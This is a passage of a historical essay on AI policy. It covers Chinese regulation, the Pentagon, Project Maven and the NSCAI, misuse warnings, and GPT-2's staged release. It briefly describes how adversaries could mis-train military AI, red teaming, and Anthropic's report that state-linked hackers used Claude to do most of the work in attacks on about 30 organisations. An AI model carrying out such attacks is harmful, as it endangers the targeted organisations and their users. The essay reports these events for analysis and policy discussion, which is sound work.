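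The plan's best-known target, in DigiChina's translation, is for China to be the "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese has no articles, and the word translated as "primary" can also mean "major", so the State Council may have promised only that China would be *a* major centre. The rest of the plan makes the bolder meaning more likely. A government can want to lead the world in a technology and also want to regulate it at home, though *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes control and growth as competing aims that have shaped Chinese AI policy since 2017.

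### From white papers to binding rules

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, published the 2018 white paper. The paper listed six kinds of AI security risk, from tampered training data and unexplainable algorithms to mass unemployment and threats to the political system. Also under the heading of AI security, it recommended using AI for "information censorship" and to monitor public opinion. The academy also wanted AI to be more consistent with human values and hoped that countries would avoid an AI arms race.

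Two sets of principles followed in 2019. On 25 May the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a new state-backed laboratory, published the Beijing AI Principles with leading universities and an industry group that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The Beijing AI Principles encouraged research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence, which the State Council's plan had not mentioned. On 17 June an expert committee under the science ministry issued eight governance principles. The committee called for more transparent, reliable and controllable AI systems and for continuing research on the risks of more advanced AI.

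The same committee's ethical norms of September 2021 included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan considers this the first hint that worries about the most advanced systems had entered Chinese policy, but notes that the norms were soft law from a single ministry. That year Wen Gao, a member of the plan's advisory committee, co-wrote a paper on AGI that might repeatedly improve itself. He and his colleagues wrote that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Gao is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, so the leaders knew at least one advocate of this view.

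The binding rules dealt with more immediate matters. In April 2018, three ministries issued national rules for testing self-driving cars on public roads, which required a driver at the wheel who was ready to take over. From January 2020, online video services had to label fakes made with deep learning and could not use them to spread false news.

The most ambitious rules covered recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in news feeds, shops and video apps. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, published a draft in August 2021. It issued the final version with three other agencies on 31 December 2021, made it public on 4 January 2022 and brought it into force on 1 March. The rules gave users the right to switch recommendations off. They barred companies from using algorithms to charge some customers unreasonably more than others, and required them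 to register any algorithm that could sway public opinion.

An analyst quoted in Fortune's *China's Big Tech built some of the world's most powerful algorithms* (2022) thought that half the rules concerned consumers' rights and half "tightening content control online". The rules required the companies to spread "positive energy", the party's term for uplifting and politically acceptable content, and to carry out "safety/security evaluations". Sheehan explains that these evaluations were meant to catch politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' rights, not technical failures.

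One provision did address physical danger, by protecting workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, lists investigative journalism among the influences on Chinese AI rules. In September 2020, a widely read magazine article described delivery riders who ran red lights to meet an algorithm's ever shorter time limits. The software did what the platforms wanted but endangered the riders, much like the side effects described in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

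At the end of 2016, China rated "statement" on the four-level scale, solely because of the position paper on autonomous weapons. By the end of 2021 it rated "binding rule", and the rules on road tests and fake videos would have been enough for that rating even without the algorithm rules. China still had only statements on loss of control.

In 2026 Chinese policy treats loss of control as a risk in its own right, alongside politically unacceptable content. This follows a September 2025 framework from the country's most influential AI standards body, which Sheehan and Singer analyse in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). In November 2026 a largely Chinese group of experts led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh published recommendations in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. They recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before release and keeping a way to shut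 systems down, but they were not speaking for any government.

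## The Pentagon, Google and the National Security Commission on AI

The Pentagon had treated AI as part of its rivalry with China and Russia since 2014, three years before China released the plan that American officials cited when they argued for a national AI strategy. In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, the defense secretary, announced what became known as the Third Offset Strategy. An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an opponent's other advantages. The United States had relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s to offset a larger Soviet army, and on stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons from the 1970s, but by 2014 China and Russia had precision-guided weapons too.

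Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, led the new strategy and focused it mainly on AI, especially teams of people and machines. In 2016 the Pentagon planned to spend about $18 billion on the strategy over five years. Work said that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, except perhaps where events move too fast for people to react. He worried that an authoritarian rival might gain an advantage by being less careful.

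### The Defense Science Board on trust

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, studied what was holding back the military use of autonomy. It finished gathering evidence in August 2015, seven months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The Defense Science Board (2016) urged the Pentagon to move faster, partly because adversaries could buy much of the same technology, but it considered trust the central problem.

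The board wanted commanders' trust in a machine to match its abilities, since too much trust would lead them to use it where it fails and too little would leave a good system unused. Operators therefore need to know when a machine is outside the conditions it was designed for. The board wanted machines that monitor their own condition, let people intervene, and record the reasons for their decisions. It also warned that people are bad at suddenly taking over a problem from an automated system, as investigators of the Tesla and Uber crashes later found.

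The board shared a concern that British MPs also heard that year about testing software that keeps learning. The Fiscal Times' *Pentagon Scientists Worry the US Is Losing the Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* quotes the board as calling existing test methods "inadequate" for such software. The board proposed testing systems throughout their lives, with heavy use of simulation. It also suggested giving operators a machine's training history so they would know what to expect from it. These ideas were sensible but left open how much testing is enough.

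The board pointed out that a military system will face people trying to defeat it, which a warehouse robot rarely does. An enemy could feed false signals to the system's sensors or "mis-train" it. For example, soldiers could drive ambulances past a surveillance drone until it learned to ignore them, then use ambulances to carry troops. The board's main remedy was red teaming, in which an independent group attacks a system as an enemy would, from the first design onwards. AI laboratories now routinely red-team their models before releasing them.

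The Defense Science Board had little interest in superintelligence. It treated the warnings from Stephen Hawking and the signatories of the 2015 weapons letter mostly as a threat to public acceptance. It listed abstraction, transfer of skills and general-purpose reasoning as abilities machines might acquire in the "long term", without giving a date, and large language models had acquired a good deal of all three within a decade.

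### Project Maven

On 26 April 2017 Work signed a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven was to supply software that would find and classify objects in the video and alert the analysts, and to add new versions to existing systems in "90-day sprints". The team started with 38 classes of objects, according to a later Department of Defense article. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the team began with six members and put its software to use in the fight against Islamic State unusually quickly.

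Work's memo, which founded the Pentagon's best-known AI project less than a year after the board's study, repeated the board's demand for speed but none of its concerns about testing. It treated delay as the main risk. It put a Pentagon lawyer on the steering group, but did not mention errors or what analysts should do if the software mislabelled something. These omissions do not prove that the team neglected testing, and analysts still reviewed the results.

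Google's part in Maven became public in March 2018. 9to5Google reported that the company supplied object recognition software that was already open source, and said the system would only flag images for people to review. Google described the uses as "non-offensive", according to Global News. Employees replied that better analysis of drone video could also mean better targeting of drone strikes. In an open letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, they wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", and asked him to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology".

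The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported it in April, and Digital Trends later put the number above 4,000. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that dozens of employees resigned in May, though Gizmodo, which broke the story, counted about a dozen. On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until 2019. Maven continued despite the protest because other contractors, notably Palantir, carried on the work.

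### What became of Google's pledge

A week later, Google published its *AI Principles*, which list applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*.

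The words "principal purpose" limited the new rule's scope. Software that finds vehicles in drone video is not itself a weapon, so Google could arguably have renewed the Maven contract without breaking the rule. Still, in October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with its AI principles.

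On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list, including the pledge on weapons. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies should work with governments to support national security. In the revised principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but did not rule out any kind of product.

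Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It maintained that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts.

The courts have split over this. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two designations as "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court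 to rehear the case. Morse thought the court probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

Google, by contrast, agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* describes the contract as having no exceptions for surveillance or autonomous weapons. But a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post quotes wording said to be from the contract, under which the AI "should not be used for" either without appropriate human oversight. Google has no right under the contract to veto the government's lawful decisions, which would have been the most obvious way to enforce that restriction, and it must adjust its safety filters on request.

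Hours before the news broke, more than 560 Google employees had published a letter opposing such a deal. About seven times as many had signed in 2018, when the workforce was much smaller, and this time the company did not back down. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the researcher Alex Turner describes his unsuccessful opposition to the contract from inside the company. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that another DeepMind employee, the engineer Sofia Liguori, resigned in October over military work.

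By May the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the War Department, had agreements with eight companies to run their AI on classified networks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, more discretion than Google kept. It also notes that without new laws, all such limits depend on the contracts.

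### The Pentagon's own principles

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI on 24 February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had drafted them while Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was its chairman. The principles cover all military AI, including software for logistics and maintenance.

| Principle | What it asks of the Pentagon |
| --- | --- |
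| Responsible | People use judgement and remain answerable for how they develop and use AI |
| Equitable | Staff take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology and can audit its data and methods |
| Reliable | Each system has well-defined uses, and engineers test it for those uses throughout its life |
| Governable | People can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off |

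The principles on traceability, reliability and control closely resemble the Defense Science Board's 2016 advice. None of the five principles sets a test that a system must pass or a penalty for ignoring it. In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the department to put all five into practice, with training, testing and a supply of trained staff.

### The National Security Commission on AI

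Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018, in the defence act for 2019. Congress wanted advice on how to develop AI for national security, including advice on ethics and on risks under the law of war. Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the Trump administration chose the other three.

Schmidt chaired the commission, and Work, who had left government by then, was the vice-chair. The members included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; and Andrew Moore, who ran AI for Google's cloud business. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel in 2009, was also a member. So was Jason Matheny, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and knew the arguments about catastrophic risk well.

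The commissioners understood the technology, but several worked for companies that stood to gain from the spending they proposed. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI companies while he was chair, though it found no sign that he had broken any ethics rules. The commission also met in private until 2020, when the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, won a court ruling that its meetings had to be open.

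The commissioners approved the final report unanimously on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Their main finding was that the government was not organised or funded to win the technological competition with China. They wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They also proposed doubling civilian AI research spending each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and raising the Pentagon's to $8 billion a year by 2025. VentureBeat quotes them describing $40 billion as a "modest down payment", with hundreds of billions to follow.

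The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Final Report* (2021) has separate chapters on autonomous weapons and on "justified confidence" in AI systems. The commission argued for testing on practical grounds. If systems fail unpredictably, it argued, commanders will not use them, Congress will not fund them and the public will not support them. The commission wanted better ways to test AI, more money for testing, and a senior official responsible for the subject in each national security agency.

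The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because they did not expect Russia or China to honour one and nobody could verify compliance. They thought properly tested weapons could comply with the law of war if a human commander had authorised their use. But they wanted the United States to state publicly that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. They proposed talks with both countries on how AI might escalate a crisis, and research on how to verify future arms control agreements.

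Some of the commission's proposals became law before the final report appeared, because it had been sending Congress interim recommendations since 2019.

| Proposal | Position at the end of 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| Have the Pentagon's Joint AI Center report to its top leaders | Law since January 2021 |
| Set up a defence and intelligence committee on new technology | The same law allowed the Pentagon to do so |
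| Give academic researchers shared computing power and data | The same law created a task force to plan it |
| Subsidise chip factories in the United States | The same law set up a programme, but Congress gave it no money until 2022 |
| Spend $32 billion a year on civilian AI research by 2026 | Not law |
| Found an academy to train digital staff for the government | Not law |
| Promise that only people may authorise nuclear weapons | Not law |

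Others had also lobbied for some of these measures, especially the chip subsidies, so the commission does not deserve all the credit. A second defence act, in December 2021, adopted some of the commission's smaller proposals, including metrics for the Pentagon's readiness to use AI.

At the end of 2016 this case rated "inquiry" on the four-level scale, because of the Defense Science Board's study. The Third Offset's billions of dollars don't count, because they were for developing AI, and the 2012 directive falls under the case on autonomous weapons. By the end of 2021 the case rated "commitment", because the Joint AI Center, which the Pentagon had set up in 2018, had staff working on testing and on the ethical principles, which were themselves only a statement.

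### Did the race help or harm safety?

Inside Defense observed that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence put most of its findings in terms of competition with China. The commission was somewhat uneasy about calling this competition a race, and its *Final Report* says that it "is not like the space race to the moon". But politicians understood the idea of a race, and it gave them a reason to act.

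"Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple model to show why a race might be dangerous. Two teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus *s*. The faster team wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by its rival at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

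If the leading team has safety level *s* and is ahead in capability by *Δ*, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *Δ*, so it can expect at most about *s* − *Δ* from winning. If it accepts defeat, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It will therefore cut its safety to win whenever *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader has to keep *s* at or below that level to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.25, the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

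The formula gives some support to both sides of the dispute. People who want to stay ahead of China can argue that a larger lead leaves more room for caution, and their critics that talk of a race raises *e*. The commission tried to address both points by proposing money to extend the lead and talks to reduce the hostility. The model assumes that the winner takes everything and that each side knows how capable the other is. Neither was true of military AI in 2021, so the model's numbers can't be used to estimate the actual risk.

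The best evidence that the framing helped is that the National AI Initiative Act, with its framework for managing AI risks, passed as part of the annual defence act. A separate bill on AI safety would have been much less likely to pass. Armies also have their own reasons to want reliable machines, since a weapon that misidentifies its target may hit their own troops.

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, in line with the commission's advice. The two leaders probably would not have discussed this if AI had remained a matter for science agencies.

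Some evidence, however, suggests that rivalry crowded out other concerns. None of the commission's headline funding figures was for safety research. After the White House's 2016 recommendations, officials kept watching foreign progress in AI but seem to have stopped watching for signs of general AI. Google cited competition when it dropped its pledge in 2025. In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon treated a company's safety restrictions as a threat to national security.

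Much of that evidence comes from after 2021. Before then, there were few proposals in Washington for strict AI safety laws that a race could have crowded out. Framing AI as a race did draw attention to some kinds of safety, mainly whether a system works as its commander expects and resists attack. It did much less to encourage limits on how the military may use a working system.

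## Warnings of misuse and the delayed release of GPT-2

The Pentagon worried mostly about rival states, which can pay for their own AI research. Criminals and propagandists often lack the money for this, but they hardly needed it because AI researchers published most of their methods and much of their code. Between 2016 and 2019, some researchers began to ask how hostile people would use this work and whether laboratories should keep publishing it. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version.

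### Automated hacking and the first deepfakes

On 4 August 2016, seven computer systems competed in Las Vegas in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, the DARPA contest that the White House mentioned in its 2016 report. More than 100 teams had entered. The organisers had written new software with deliberately hidden flaws. Without human help, each system had to find the flaws, repair its own copy and look for weaknesses in its rivals' copies, all within seconds. According to DARPA's *CGC*, teams also scored points for keeping their software working, so they could not protect it simply by switching it off.

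DARPA (2016) awarded the first prize of $2 million to Mayhem, a system built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure. Zurier reported in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (2016) that Mayhem won despite crashing more than halfway through the contest. Mayhem used symbolic execution, a method that treats a program's input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would lead to each part of the program. It then played against human experts at a hackers' convention and finished last, as DARPA's Mike Walker, who ran the first contest, had predicted.

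In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker called the final "clear proof of principle" that computers could defend networks at machine speed. The final showed equally well that computers could find ways to break into networks.

Deepfakes attracted much more public attention. Late in 2017, a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which he had used software to put celebrities' faces on other people's bodies. Motherboard, VICE's technology site, published the first detailed article about them that December, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*. By mid-January, other Reddit users had made an app that let people with little technical skill use the hobbyist's method.

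### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) was the first broad study of how people might deliberately use AI to do harm. It grew out of a February 2017 workshop at Oxford for experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The two lead authors worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The other 24 included staff of OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank) and the security company Endgame. Dario Amodei, Roman Yampolskiy and Paul Scharre were among them.

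The group considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and it left out accidents, unemployment and arms races. It predicted three changes if defences did not improve. AI would expand existing threats by making attacks cheaper. It would introduce new threats, such as imitating a particular person's voice or tricking a driverless car with an altered road sign. It would also make the typical attack more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

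Brundage and colleagues' main example of an expanding threat was "spear phishing", in which a fraudster researches a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This is profitable only if the average gain per message exceeds the cost of preparing it. To use invented figures, if an hour's research costs $20 and one message in 20 succeeds, each success must bring in more than $400. If software does the same work for 10 cents, the threshold falls to $2, and almost everybody becomes a target. This is why Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken the trade-off between the number of attacks and their quality.

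The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* divided the threats into three domains. Digital security covered hacking, fraud and attacks on AI systems themselves. Physical security covered drones and other robots, which a single attacker might one day use in large numbers. Political security covered surveillance, propaganda and faked video. The report predicted that authoritarian governments would gain the most from these political uses, and that people would be much harder to protect from manipulation than computers from hacking.

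The four recommendations were general and non-binding. The group wanted policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and AI researchers to take responsibility for harmful uses of their work and warn the people concerned. It also wanted the field to adopt proven practices from areas such as computer security, especially red teaming, and to bring more kinds of people into the discussion.

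The group's ideas about openness had more influence, though it offered them only as subjects for research. One was to assess the risks of some results before publishing them, and another was to share certain work only with trusted organisations. A third was "central access", in which customers use a model on its owner's computers but never receive a copy. Brundage and colleagues also warned companies against using fears of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

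### How the forecasts have held up

The forecasts about impersonation came true fairly quickly. In 2019 an insurer reported that the head of a British energy company had sent €220,000 to fraudsters after a call from someone who sounded like his boss. The claim that the fraudsters had used AI rested on the insurer's account. Brundage and colleagues had also suggested that software might eventually pose as another person in a video chat. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues.

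Faked video had much less effect on politics at first. MIT Technology Review's *The year deepfakes went mainstream* (2020) found that the vast majority of deepfakes were still pornographic. The harm fell mainly on women, including an investigative journalist whom the harassment silenced for a time. In 2019 Virginia extended its law on intimate images to cover fakes, Texas made it a crime to use deepfakes to influence an election, and California passed laws on both kinds of deepfake.

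Propagandists later began using language models, with modest results. In May 2024, OpenAI said it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its models. The campaigns had links to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, and OpenAI did not think its models had helped any of them reach a much larger audience.

AI-assisted hacking took longer to appear than many experts expected. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but cited a survey at a security conference in which 62% of respondents expected one within a year. By the end of 2021 the public evidence still came mostly from researchers' demonstrations, though an outsider can rarely tell whether an attacker used AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations. It estimated that Claude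 had done 80 to 90% of the work. Brundage and colleagues had warned of this kind of attack, but it came more than two years after the five-year period ended.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) warned of terrorists using swarms of autonomous drones, one of its most alarming scenarios, but this had not happened by the end of 2021. The report was right that cheap drones would be hard and expensive to stop, as both sides in Ukraine learned after 2022. However, people flew most of those drones, so falling prices mattered more than AI.

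### What OpenAI withheld

By 2019, Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI. He was heavily involved in the decision about GPT-2, according to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019).

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages linked from well-rated Reddit posts. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the first GPT. It could continue any passage a user gave it and, less reliably, answer questions, summarise and translate, with no training for those tasks. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects, such as Brexit, but sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

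OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only a much smaller version, withholding the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse and automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other laboratories could build the same model, but hoped to give researchers time to discuss the consequences first.

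OpenAI set no date for a full release and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Also released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
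| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | A better detector and an updated report |

While it was releasing GPT-2 in stages, OpenAI arranged for four outside research groups to study the larger versions. OpenAI initially reported slightly lower parameter counts for the smaller versions, such as 117 million for the first, and some accounts still use them. The date of the last release comes from Synced (2019).

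### How convincing readers found it

Two of those outside researchers, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain, tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first study, a person picked the most readable of the model's attempts to continue a New York Times article. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found such stories credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the newspaper.

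The second study used no human editor, because someone producing propaganda on a large scale would not read every story. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) includes Kreps and McCain's account of the study. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three largest versions of GPT-2, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. A simple program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

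The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. A score of 6.91 means an average of almost 3 out of 4 on each question. The difference between the last two scores was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and OpenAI gave it as a reason for releasing the full model.

The averages probably understate what the full model added, because a propagandist can discard the bad stories and use the best. The full model received 19 perfect ratings, while the 774-million-parameter version received 14. But the stories were not very good. One, from the 355-million-parameter version, described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Many readers could not follow the stories' logic, and some suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author.

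OpenAI's best detector for GPT-2 text was right about 95% of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. Suppose a website receives a million posts and 10,000 of them are machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of post catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also wrongly flags 49,500 human-written ones, so only 16% of the posts it flags are machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the share rises to 91%.

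In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had monitored online forums and found people discussing using GPT-2 for spam, but none who had written the software to do it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could learn little this way about governments and skilled criminals, who do not plan in public. They also noted that withholding the model no longer offered much protection, because a determined group could now build its own.

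### Critics and defenders

Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists before the announcement but, as far as one critic quoted by The Next Web knew, not to any outside researchers. EFF complained that OpenAI had published a list of dangers without seriously assessing them, and blamed the company for headlines about a robot apocalypse. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that the company wanted to start a discussion about who should assess such risks and how. The aim was reasonable, but outside experts could have contributed more to that discussion if they had seen the model.

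EFF also disputed OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. EFF was right that the comparison was poor, because no equivalent fix exists for gullible readers. A delay can still be useful if people use it to build detectors and learn to be suspicious of what they read.

In The Gradient's *OpenAI*, Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued that secrecy suits technologies that destroy things, such as nuclear weapons, but not those that deceive. He said that Stalin could deceive people with falsified photographs because few knew it was possible, whereas Photoshop did little damage because everybody knew about it. Zhang therefore wanted OpenAI to release the model, or at least set a date for doing so. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied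 that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Zhang's argument is stronger for faked pictures of presidents than for spam or fake reviews, which work by quantity. It also does little to address the harm of pornographic deepfakes, whose victims suffer even when viewers know the video is fake.

Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, told VentureBeat that withholding the model would hurt the students and academics with the least money and do little to stop malicious users. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost about $100,000, which a government that wanted to influence an election could easily afford. But he saw value in the few months before somebody succeeded, and he did not know whether it was better to release the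 model or withhold it.

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published theirs, *OpenGPT-2*, before OpenAI released the full model. Their success supports Anandkumar's point, since two students had done what OpenAI hoped to delay. But it took them about six months, roughly as much time as OpenAI had wanted to gain.

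Nobody knows whether delaying GPT-2's release prevented any harm. The model was probably too unreliable to do much damage, so the critics were right that OpenAI exaggerated the immediate danger. In OpenAI's defence, the delay let it practise delaying a release with a fairly harmless model before it had a dangerous one.

### Who should decide

OpenAI wanted the field to agree on norms for publishing risky research, and worked on them with the Partnership on AI. The laboratories behind Grover, a similar model that wrote fake news, also released it in stages. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to discuss the possible harms of their work. However, the laboratories had no binding agreement, and each still decided for itself what to publish.

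OpenAI's agreement with its research partners required them to submit papers to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and let OpenAI block publication on safety grounds. Researchers who wanted access to the next model had a reason not to embarrass the company. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), from Stanford University, suggested a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly to remove this pressure, but the laboratories did not set one up.

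Staged release also fails if somebody leaks the model. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the model itself. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the model leaked 12 days later.

### GPT-3 and controlled access

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 through central access, one of the arrangements that Brundage and colleagues had proposed for study. OpenAI could refuse applications, limit what customers built and cut off anyone who broke its rules. It could do none of this with GPT-2 once people had copies.

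GPT-3 was also better at writing convincing fake news articles, a misuse OpenAI had feared in 2019. In the company's own tests, people correctly judged whether a short news article was written by GPT-3 or a human only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI nevertheless began offering GPT-3 to selected customers immediately, and removed the waiting list in November 2021.

Controlled access has a commercial advantage, because a company cannot easily charge for a model that everybody can download. OpenAI said openly that it needed income for its research and that it could respond to misuse more easily if it kept control of the model. Since both safety and profit favored controlled access, the decision is poor evidence of how much weight OpenAI gave to either. The 2019 decision to delay GPT-2 is better evidence, because OpenAI had no product to protect at the time.

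The arrangement controlled only OpenAI's own model. Leahy, who had decided against publishing his replication of GPT-2, co-founded a volunteer group called EleutherAI in 2020 to build open alternatives to GPT-3. By the end of 2021 it had released a model with 6 billion parameters, four times as many as the GPT-2 model OpenAI had withheld.

Companies now restrict some models because of abilities they have demonstrated. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The company gave access only to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. This is much closer to responsible disclosure than the GPT-2 decision was, because the software's owners can fix the flaws. Whether automation favours defenders, as Walker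 hoped in 2016, now depends on who gets the tool first.

At the end of 2016, this case rated "statement" on the four-level scale. DARPA had spent millions on its contest, but the contest was meant to protect ordinary software, not to deal with hostile uses of AI. By the end of 2021, the case rated "binding rule" because some American states had passed laws on deepfakes. No law restricted when or to whom OpenAI or any other American laboratory could release a language model.

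## International principles: the OECD, the Council of Europe and UNESCO

A company that puts a language model on the internet can reach users in most countries on the same day, so no single country's law can deal with all of the risks. Apart from the Geneva talks on weapons, governments began to discuss AI together in April 2016. By the end of 2021 they had agreed on several sets of non-binding principles. The principles' clearest effect so far has been on how later laws define AI.

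### The G7, the IEEE and a UN crime institute

The technology ministers of the Group of Seven (G7) met in Takamatsu, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2016. Their host, Sanae Takaichi, proposed international guidelines for AI research. She wanted to develop them with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which writes standards for its members. Her officials handed out eight draft principles, which appear in the *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. They included the principles that people should be able to control AI systems and that the systems should not endanger anyone's life or body.

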